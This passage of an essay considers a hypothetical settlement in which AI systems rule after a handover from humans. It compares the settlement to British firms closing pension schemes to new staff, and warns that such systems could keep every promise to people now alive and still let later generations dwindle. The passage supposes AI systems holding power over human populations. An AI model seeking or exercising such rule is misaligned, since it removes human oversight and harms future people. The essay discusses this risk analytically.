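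They would therefore depend on the decisions of the AI systems that ruled them and of the humans who were alive before the handover. Those humans might look after themselves first. When British companies found their pension schemes too expensive, many closed them to new employees, while existing members kept what they had been promised or went on building up benefits. Existing members could object or threaten to strike, unlike people who hadn't yet joined the company.

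The same could happen in a settlement with AI systems. It might guarantee a home and an income to everyone alive on the day it took effect, but let the systems decide the terms for their grandchildren. The systems could keep every promise and still let the human population dwindle to nothing. To prevent that, the people negotiating would have to insist on the same guarantees for everyone born later, and on some limit to the systems' influence over who was born. They might have to accept less for themselves in return.
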